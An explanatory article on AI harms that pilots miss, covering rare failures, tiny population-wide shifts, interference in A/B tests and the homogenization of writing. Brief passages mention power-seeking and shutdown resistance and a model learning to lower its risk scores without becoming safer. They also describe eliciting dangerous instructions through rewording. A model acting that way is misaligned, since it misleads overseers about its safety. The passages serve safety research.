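# AI harms that small trials miss and that appear only at population scale

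## What a pilot measures and what it leaves out

Population-scale harms of artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that a trial on a few thousand people misses and that appear once a large part of a population uses the system. Companies and governments often decide whether to release a system based on small trials, though far more people may use it after release. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A trial on 10,000 people would include one in 100,000 of them. A larger, longer or better-designed trial would have caught some of the harms that small trials miss. Others depend on how many people use the system at the same time, so a trial on a small fraction of users does not show them.

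### Pilots, staged rollouts and A/B tests

A pilot is a trial of an AI system on a small share of its eventual users before general release. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots of an assistant that answers questions from official British guidance. On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a phone app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Answers were 90% accurate, up from 76% at the team's earliest benchmark, and took 10.7 seconds on average. The team counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into harmful output and found that the safeguards had stopped them all. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful. Pilots like this one compare a product with a target or an earlier version, and each of these figures measures individual answers, attempts or users.

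In a staged rollout, the provider releases the system to a growing share of users and checks it at each step. GOV.UK Chat went to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had used it by the official launch on 14 May, with the same level of performance as in the pilot. The app then had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so even after its launch the assistant could reach less than 1% of the British population. At Microsoft, the early steps of a rollout may use only a few thousand samples, according to Akinci and Chiu's *Experimentation in Generative AI*. Teams there use these steps to see whether a feature works as expected and whether any user metrics move, but do not base a final decision to ship on them.

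An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares their average outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the version. Large technology firms combine A/B tests with staged rollouts. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes rollouts that consist of a series of A/B tests, each with a larger share of users on the new version. Analysts often summarise the series using only the result of the test with the most statistical power.

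### Five reasons a pilot can miss a harm

The simplest reason a pilot misses a harm is that the harm is rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 questions, the roughly 26,500 questions in the two GOV.UK pilots would produce about a quarter of a case on average, so the team would most likely see none. If a billion people each asked one question a week, they would get about 10,000 dangerous answers a week.

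A harm can also affect everyone but be too small in each person to notice. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, argues that a 1% bias per interaction towards telling users what they want to hear amounts, across a population, to a measurable loss in the supply of accurate information. The paper does not measure this loss. Suppose a system moves opinion on an evenly divided question by half a percentage point. Among 50 million voters, that is 250,000 people, but a survey comparing 5,000 users with 5,000 non-users has an uncertainty of about two points either way, too much to reliably detect the shift.

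Other harms affect how much people differ from one another, so scoring each person separately misses them. Suppose 200 students write an essay with an AI assistant and 200 write one without, and a teacher marks each essay on its own. The assisted essays may all get better marks but be more alike. This is an example of homogenization, a reduction in the differences between people's writing, ideas or opinions. Adding more students would not help if the teacher still marked one essay at a time. It would help to compare the essays with each other, for example by measuring the average similarity of all pairs within each group. Even 200 essays give 19,900 pairs. A/B tests can include such measures. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, note that experimenters regularly compare quantities other than averages, such as the delay that only the slowest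 1% of connections exceed.

Some harms depend on coverage, the share of a population that uses the system at a given time. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces the study of this kind of dependence in epidemiology to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected from events whose frequency does not. Infection is the standard example of the first kind. A person's risk of catching a disease is the product of three quantities: how often they meet others, how likely a meeting with an infected person is to transmit the disease, and what share of the others are infected. A vaccine lowers the chance of transmission for the person who takes it. When many people take it, fewer people are infected, so the risk to the unvaccinated falls too. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 recorded 8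 cases among the vaccinated and 162 in a placebo group of nearly the same size, an efficacy of 95%. That figure measures how well the vaccine protects the person who receives it. The trial had too few participants to change the course of the epidemic around them, so it could not measure what mass vaccination would do for everyone else.

A person's use of AI may harm others. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person gains at first by handing tasks to an AI system. As more people do so, AI-generated material enters the training data of later systems and degrades them, and for the most important kinds of task everyone ends up worse off. The severity in any field depends on how strongly the generated material flows back into training, which no pilot of a single product would reveal.

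People who never open a chatbot can still be exposed to AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use a tool, from ambient exposure, which comes from living among institutions and people who use one. For example, an insurer may process a claim with AI, and one person's activity can change what an algorithm shows to that person's friends. Data on a product's users leave out people who have only ambient exposure.

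Finally, a pilot may be too short to detect harms that build up slowly. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, by Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety check on its own, but together the conversations could reshape the student's decisions and emotional attachments. Parikh and colleagues liken short experiments on AI to a study of diet that measures a single meal in a laboratory. Loss of skill is another slow harm. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) cites a report that experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) lost skill after working routinely with AI assistance. The paper's own theoretical model compares two people who rely on AI in the same way today, one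 who adopted it recently and keeps years of independent practice, and one who has lost that expertise. A short pilot could not tell them apart. In the model, losing skill doesn't change the threshold for adopting AI, but it does change whether people can go back, so a slow harm may be hard to undo by the time anyone has measured it.

Waiting is also difficult because a model update in the middle of a study changes what is being studied. The control group may also not last. Halloran describes how, once the COVID-19 vaccines had proved effective, there was broad agreement that volunteers on the placebo should get the vaccine, which made it harder to measure how long protection lasted.

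| Why a pilot can miss the harm | What the pilot's data look like | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| It is too rare | Usually no cases at all | A larger sample |
| It is too small per person | A difference smaller than the noise | A larger sample |
| It is a property of differences between people | Normal or improved individual scores | A measure taken across users |
| It depends on coverage | Users and non-users equally affected, and barely | Wider coverage, or assignment of whole groups |
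| It is slow | No change yet | Time |

A single harm can fall into several rows. A slight political bias in a chatbot's answers might be detectable only in a large sample, spread further as users talk to non-users, and take years to affect an election.

### Interference and the total effect

The standard analysis of an A/B test assumes that there is no interference, meaning that one person's use of a system does not change another person's outcome. Under that assumption, the gap between the two groups in a small test is a fair estimate of the total effect, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone used the system and the average outcome if no one did. When there is interference, the gap and the total effect are different quantities and can have opposite signs.

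A simple formula makes the difference visible. Let a person's outcome be

Y = a + b·z + c·p

where z is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and p is coverage, from 0 to 1. The number a is the outcome in a world without the system, b is what a person gains by using it, and c is what happens to everyone, users and non-users alike, as coverage goes from nothing to full. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, use a formula of this form, except that they replace overall coverage with the share of a person's own contacts who have the new version.

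At coverage p, the average outcome is a + b + c·p for users and a + c·p for non-users. An A/B test measures the difference between them, which is b at every coverage because c·p cancels. The total effect is b + c, the difference between the average outcome when everyone uses the system (a + b + c) and when no one does (a). Pouget-Abadie and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their version of the model. An ordinary randomized test of N people gives b − c/(N − 1) on average, and the correction is negligible with 10,000 people.

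As an invented example, suppose the system writes job applications and Y is the number of useful replies a job seeker gets in a month. Let a = 10, b = +1 and c = −3. An applicant who uses the system then gets one more reply than an applicant who does not, and the flood of applications at full coverage reduces every applicant's replies by three.

| Coverage | Average user | Average non-user | A/B result | Population average |
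|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 1% | 10.97 | 9.97 | +1 | 9.98 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 8.5 | +1 | 9 |
| 100% | 8 | – | – | 8 |

Every test measures a gain of 1, but full release causes a loss of 2. The population average falls from the start, but at 1% coverage it falls by only 0.02, spread over everyone. Applicants would not correct the problem by themselves, because at any coverage a person who gives up the system loses a reply.

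Vaccine researchers split the effect in the same way. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* defines the total effect as the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect. The direct effect is what a person's own vaccination changes when coverage is held fixed. The indirect effect is what a change in coverage does to people whose own vaccination status stays the same. In the job seekers' case, the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −3.

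Experiments on computer networks show the same pattern. Spang and colleagues had ten applications share one link and let some of them open two connections while the others opened one. In every test, the applications with two connections got 100% more data through than the others. When all ten used two, none of them gained, because the link's capacity had not changed. The share of data that had to be sent again was 200% higher when all ten used two connections than when all used one. The A/B tests showed no difference between the groups on this measure, because the extra connections raised it equally for both.

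The error can also hide a benefit. With Netflix, the same researchers tested a limit on video data rates, applying it to 5% of traffic on one congested link and 95% on a similar one. In both A/B tests, the limited traffic moved about 5% more slowly than the rest. But traffic on the mostly limited link moved 12% faster than traffic on the mostly unlimited one, because the limit had relieved congestion for everybody.

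The formula describes a special case in which coverage affects users and non-users equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Where coverage affects them unequally, the gap changes as a rollout proceeds. Han and colleagues show a test at LinkedIn in which the measured gain shrank as the new version reached more of the market, plausibly because the people who had it were competing with each other. A shrinking gap is a warning, but there would be no such warning in the job seekers' case. Both groups would do worse, and an analyst could easily attribute that to a bad month for hiring.

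Researchers can no longer observe the baseline for the total effect of general-purpose chatbots, which is a world where nobody uses them. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned use of AI by the control group among the threats to such trials. For a new version of an existing product, researchers can instead ask the narrower question of what happens when everyone moves from the old version to the new one.

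### When a small trial cannot show a harm

A harm strictly "cannot show up in a small trial" only if it depends on coverage. The coverage term in the formula, c·p, is close to zero in a pilot, and it would drop out of the comparison even if it were larger. Better measurement therefore makes the estimate of b more precise but provides no information about c.

For the other harms, "only at population scale" loosely means that the usual small trial is unlikely to show them. A one-in-100,000 failure can happen on the first morning of a trial. A small A/B test's estimate of a slight shift in opinion is right on average but too noisy to show the shift. Growing similarity among essays can be clear in a few hundred of them once someone compares them with each other. Following a few hundred people for five years could show a loss of skill that a four-week pilot with 100,000 people could not.

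Coverage depends on the share of the people who affect one another that a trial includes, so a trial with few participants can still have full coverage. If all 400 pupils in a school use a tutoring system, the trial can reveal effects that pass between classmates. For this reason, the guidelines on randomized trials advise researchers to match the unit they randomize to the paths along which people influence each other. A trial in one school would still miss effects that spread through a national job market or the training data of the next model, because both extend beyond the school.

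Low coverage also makes a pilot safe, since a bad system can then directly hurt only a few people. Spang and colleagues describe how this safety conflicts with accuracy. When interference is present, the only fully accurate measurement comes from giving everyone the new version, and nobody would do that with an untested one.

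## Harms too rare or too small to see in a small sample

A large enough trial would show rare harms and slight shifts, and a few short formulas give the size needed.

### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose that a system harms each user with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n users all escape harm is (1 − p)^n. If a trial ends without a case, the highest risk that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance has dropped to 5%:

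(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have had no complications with an operation in a sample of more than 30 patients.

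A trial of 3,000 users with no cases is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million people harmed among a billion users. GOV.UK Chat's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick it, but that result is compatible with up to 1 in 170 such attempts succeeding. By the same formula, a trial needs 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with risk p, or 300,000 users for a harm that affects one in 100,000.

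The rule of three assumes that someone would recognise a single case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI checked about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule would put the upper limit at 1 in 233,000. But the researchers trusted their automated audit to notice only behaviours that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Together, these adjustments raised the limit to about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that limit would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

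Many harms also happen to people who don't use the system, so a single case is little evidence that the system caused it. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month, and that a chatbot raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 more crises a month. A randomized trial would need more than 1.6 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

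### Small average shifts

Similar arithmetic applies to a harm that affects everyone slightly. Researchers express the effect as d, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, d = 0.1 is 1.5 points.

A trial with n people in each of two arms, one with the system and one without, measures the difference between their averages with a standard error of √(2/n), in units of the standard deviation. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

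n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d² per arm

Detecting a shift of d = 0.1 takes 1,600 people per arm, and detecting a shift of d = 0.01 takes 160,000. The half-point change in opinion from the previous section is a shift of d = 0.01, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer on an evenly divided question is 50 percentage points.

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice in themselves, but it can matter a great deal at the extremes. Suppose a measure of distress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and everyone's score rises by that amount. The share of people above any high threshold then grows, and the higher the threshold, the larger the proportional increase.

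| Threshold (standard deviations above the old average) | Share above it before | Share above it after | Relative rise | Extra people per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.87% | 18.41% | 16% | 25 million |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 26% | 6 million |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 38% | 520,000 |

A trial that counted only people beyond two standard deviations would need about 11,000 people per arm to detect this change, seven times as many as a trial that compared averages. It is usually easier to measure the shift in the average and calculate the extra cases from it.

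That calculation depends on who moves. If a random tenth of people move by a full standard deviation and the rest don't move, the average again rises by 0.1 standard deviations, but the share beyond two standard deviations rises to 3.6%. If only people far below the threshold move and none reach it, there are no extra cases. Data on other risks suggest that averages and extremes often move together. *Public mental health from an international perspective* cites an international study in which average alcohol consumption closely tracked the prevalence of problem drinking.

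### Small risks spread over many people

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies and mothers aged 40 and above had only 13%, because the younger mothers had many more babies.

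The same could be true of a chatbot. Suppose that 1% of a billion users are vulnerable and face an added risk of 1 in 1,000, while everyone else faces an added risk of 1 in 20,000. The vulnerable group would have 10,000 extra cases and everyone else 49,500. A company that protected only the vulnerable would prevent about a sixth of the harm. Changing the system for everyone could prevent far more, though almost no individual user would benefit. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox.

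Rose also saw that a cause becomes harder to find as it becomes more common. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. When he compared populations, the whole distribution of blood pressure was higher among middle-aged civil servants in London than among Kenyan nomads. Studying why some Londoners had higher blood pressure than others could not have revealed this difference.

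Later evidence supports Rose for some diseases. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* cites an analysis of four dementia risk scores in which 84% to 91% of cases arose among people the scores had rated as normal risk. But his argument fails when a small group accounts for most cases. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that focusing on people at high risk can then be more efficient. Treating everyone also means that any side effects fall on many people who would never have been harmed. Likewise, a chatbot that became more cautious with all its users would be less useful to most of them.

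### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A few users, and a few of their queries, may account for the harm from deliberate misuse. Developers want to know before release whether any of millions of queries will get dangerous instructions out of a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this from tests in which no query obtains such instructions. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

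Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The method uses that hidden probability, which it calls the elicitation probability, in four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure each one's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
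2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score there is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

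Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 1,000. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% halves the negative logarithm of p, which is the same as taking the square root of p. If this linear trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries takes the square root again. The worst of 10,000 queries would then elicit the behavior about 3% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 18%, although the worst of the 1,000 test queries did so only once in 1,000 attempts.

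Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

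These are good results for forecasting something nobody has yet seen, but they cover an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two further assumptions, that the line stays straight and that the test set includes the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. If one query in a hundred million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million queries will probably contain none, while ten billion real queries will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from real users, scored by the chance that a reply began with an offensive word.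 The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

Better statistics can't fix this if common queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its most dangerous queries fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password, and a gentler version cut it by about 3 times on the toxic prompts. They trained only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and they caution that a model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

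Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the probability that a prompt elicits a harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the model directly. They alter a copy of the model so that harmful replies become common, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to give it. They also find that rewording a request can change the risk enormously, so testing one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter. One model gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia about once in 8 million attempts, but gave a harmful answer to a paraphrase 28% of the time.

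Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those a very long reply, and one in ten of those an endless one, the chance of an endless reply is 1 in 1,000. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. However, it generates artificial prompts, and the researchers say its probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

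OpenAI tests an unreleased model in conditions closer to real use by having it write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it can only complement the forecasting of rare failures.

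### When it is legitimate to multiply by a billion

A tiny average effect is often just noise or bias, and multiplying it by a billion then gives a very large error. Noise is a particular problem in small trials. If the true shift were d = 0.01 and many teams each ran a trial with 1,600 people per arm, about 6% of the trials would give a statistically significant result. All of these results would overstate the size of the shift by a factor of about seven or more, and about one in five would have the wrong sign.

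A larger sample reduces noise but not bias. Williams and colleagues found that their simulation had a fixed bias that obscured small changes. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than an assumption of no change in 8 of 11 categories. For smaller changes, it did so in only 3 of 9. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. A 5% difference between two models in such data would be weak evidence of a real difference, even with a very large number of conversations.

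Researchers can find bias in a measurement by running it where the answer is already known. Williams and colleagues simulated a model that was already in use and compared the result with its real behaviour. They traced most of their largest errors, including a 21-fold underestimate of how common one behaviour was, to differences between the simulation and the live product.

An estimate from a randomized trial with little bias can be multiplied by the number of users, as long as its whole range of uncertainty is multiplied too. Suppose a trial with a million people per arm records 1,100 crises among users and 1,000 among non-users. The difference is 100 per million, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190. For a billion similar users, that interval becomes 10,000 to 190,000 extra crises. The calculation is the same whether the risk is spread evenly or falls on a few people, because the average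 already accounts for both cases.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, not an estimate, so the million cases compatible with 3,000 unharmed users are a reason to run a larger trial rather than a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead people who use them in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the risk instead. Adding several limits together exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If 3,000 users suffer none of 20 kinds of harm, adding the 20 limits gives a combined risk of up to 2%, while applying the rule once to all 20 kinds together gives at most 0.1%.

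Multiplying a trial's result by the number of later users is also accurate only if those users resemble the ones in the trial and the effect on each person stays the same as coverage grows. In the job seekers' example, multiplying the A/B result by a billion applicants would predict a billion more replies a month, but full release would lead to two billion fewer.

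## Writing and ideas becoming more alike

Homogenization does not show in an average score, however large the trial, so researchers measure it by comparing texts with each other.

### How researchers measure sameness

Suppose ten people each write a short story and a teacher marks each story out of ten. Working alone, they use ten different plots and average 5.5. With an AI assistant, everyone's mark rises by one point, but seven take the first plot the assistant suggests and the other three keep their own.

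| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Stories whose plot nobody else used | 100% | 30% |
| Effective number of plots | 10 | 2.6 |
| Average similarity of two stories | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Every story has improved, yet a reader who picks two assisted stories at random has a 47% chance of getting the same plot twice.

The share of unique plots is easy to understand, but it depends on how many stories there are, since a larger collection gives each plot more chances to recur. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, therefore calculate what share of items would be unique in a random sample of fixed size m. If an item has d matches in a collection of N items, the chance that a sample containing the item includes none of its matches is

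C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over all items is the unique rate. For the assisted stories, it is 30% when m = 10 but 36% when m = 3, so a fair comparison of two groups needs the same sample size for both.

The effective number also depends on how common each plot is. It equals e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy and p is the share of stories with a given plot. Ten equally common plots give an effective number of 10. Four plots with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6, so the collection is as varied as one with 2.6 equally common plots.

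Researchers measure similarity with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as a direction in space and score the similarity of two texts as the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The table uses assumed similarities of 0.9 for two stories with the same plot and 0.7 for two with different plots. Computers can compare millions of texts this way, but the result is hard to interpret. In the example, the average similarity rises by only 0.09 even though the effective number of plots falls by three quarters.

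### Models answering the same question

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching chatbots adds less variety than a user might expect. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave the same nine words.

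Answers to different requests are a weak comparison because they don't share a topic, and their similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

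Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original study's models, and 90% of the metaphors compared time to a river. It is unclear whether this is unusually narrow, since people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

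In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues gave five models from different companies the questions from 195 New York Times debates and compared the models' essays with 1,039 essays by the original contributors. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about advertising, cultural differences and religious ritual.

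The newspaper had invited its contributors, presumably choosing people who would disagree, so ordinary people would probably repeat each other more. The models' sameness is unlikely to come from memorising old debates, because the gap was also large (84.0% against 35.6%) in six Boston Review forums from 2025 and 2026, some of which were too recent to be in the training data of three of the models.

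Asking the models for variety helped only partly. When the researchers told them to make their essays as different as possible, 45% to 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. A typical model still produced only about half of the arguments the human writers had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

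Newer models seem to present a wider range of facts than older ones. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that implied one another, and calculated the effective number of claims. Equal-sized samples could underrate varied models, because a sample may capture nearly all of a repetitive model's range but only part of a varied model's. The researchers therefore trimmed the samples until each captured the same share of its model's range.

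In most model families, models' claims became more varied between late 2022 and 2025. Every model's claims were still less varied than those in the top 40 Google results for the same topic, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Giving a model search results made its claims more varied.

### When people write with AI

Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that access to AI-generated ideas raised the quality of individual stories but made them more similar to each other (described in Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026). Similar models do not necessarily make people's work similar, because people can reject or change the suggestions.

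More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Of these, 27 had the chatbot generate much of the text. When the researchers mapped the essays by embedding, those 27 essays formed a tight cluster apart from the essays of people without AI. They were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. The other 28 people used the chatbot lightly, for example to look things up, or not at all, and their essays were spread out much like those of the people without AI.

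Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to let it do the writing. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as the people without AI, so a pilot that measured only satisfaction would have missed the change.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test, which used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Three models revised the first drafts using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved them in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. The essays still shifted considerably when the models were told only to correct the grammar.

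*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) found that AI can also flatten style while keeping most of the content. Three models polished texts written before ChatGPT. In 87% of cases, the embedding similarity between the original and the polished text was above 0.95, but the variance in writing complexity across texts fell by 21% to 50%. This is compatible with the changed conclusions in the student essays, since an essay can keep its topic and most of its points but reach a different conclusion.

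### Signs in published writing

Sourati and colleagues also looked for this narrowing in 318,490 stories on Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science papers. Variance in writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. Growth in AI-written text predicted lower variance some months later among the stories and papers, but not among the news articles. The papers were already converging before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of their convergence.

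Other evidence from academic writing is less clear. Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary within papers became more varied, and one measure of this variety rose 19% from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026. The researchers treat this as evidence against homogenization, but papers can each use a wider vocabulary and still resemble one another.

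A more direct test of resemblance measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of 25 papers drawn from each year. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% during the 2010s, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. AI is probably not the main cause, because the rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT and ended when use was presumably at its highest. The measure is also easy to distort. It initially showed a false decline because the publisher's permission notice appeared in many papers in some years and few in others.

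Some shared habits of AI-assisted writing may be short-lived. In the CHI papers, the word "delve", which many readers take as a sign of ChatGPT, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Authors may have learned to remove it, or newer models may use it less.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied a different kind of variety, the traces that an author's native language leaves in English. They trained models to identify the author's language group from the abstract of a computational linguistics paper. Random guessing among the eight groups would be right 12.5% of the time. The better model was right for 73% of papers from before 2016 and 63% of those from 2023–2025.

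Most of that drop happened before chatbots, as neural machine translation spread, and the further drop after 2022 was small enough to be chance. But accuracy fell more when current models rewrote the abstracts than it had over the years, so heavier use of AI could erase more of these traces. Some authors might welcome that if reviewers judge them by how native their English sounds.

### Different ideas in similar words

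Texts can become more alike on the surface without containing the same ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separates surface similarity from similarity of ideas using 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction model for a given dataset. These programs often include a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026.

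Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest, using one measure for the literal wording of the code and another for the approach it takes. After ChatGPT's release, the wording became more alike, but the approach did not change significantly. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data converged, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain it.

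Burtch's explanation is that competitors choose the algorithm themselves and leave the details to the AI. The essays on money and happiness fit this explanation, since those by light users stayed varied. Another result from Kim and colleagues also fits it. They gave models the main argument, background and tone of different human writers, but let the models choose the supporting arguments. Only 18% of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41% among human writers who shared a main argument.

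If people delegate more to AI, their approaches may become more alike too. Kaggle rewards competitors who find what others have missed, while most office work offers less reason to be original. Even on Kaggle, approaches were somewhat more alike in contests where more of the programs showed signs of AI use, although the association was about half as strong as for wording.

### From a trial to a whole population

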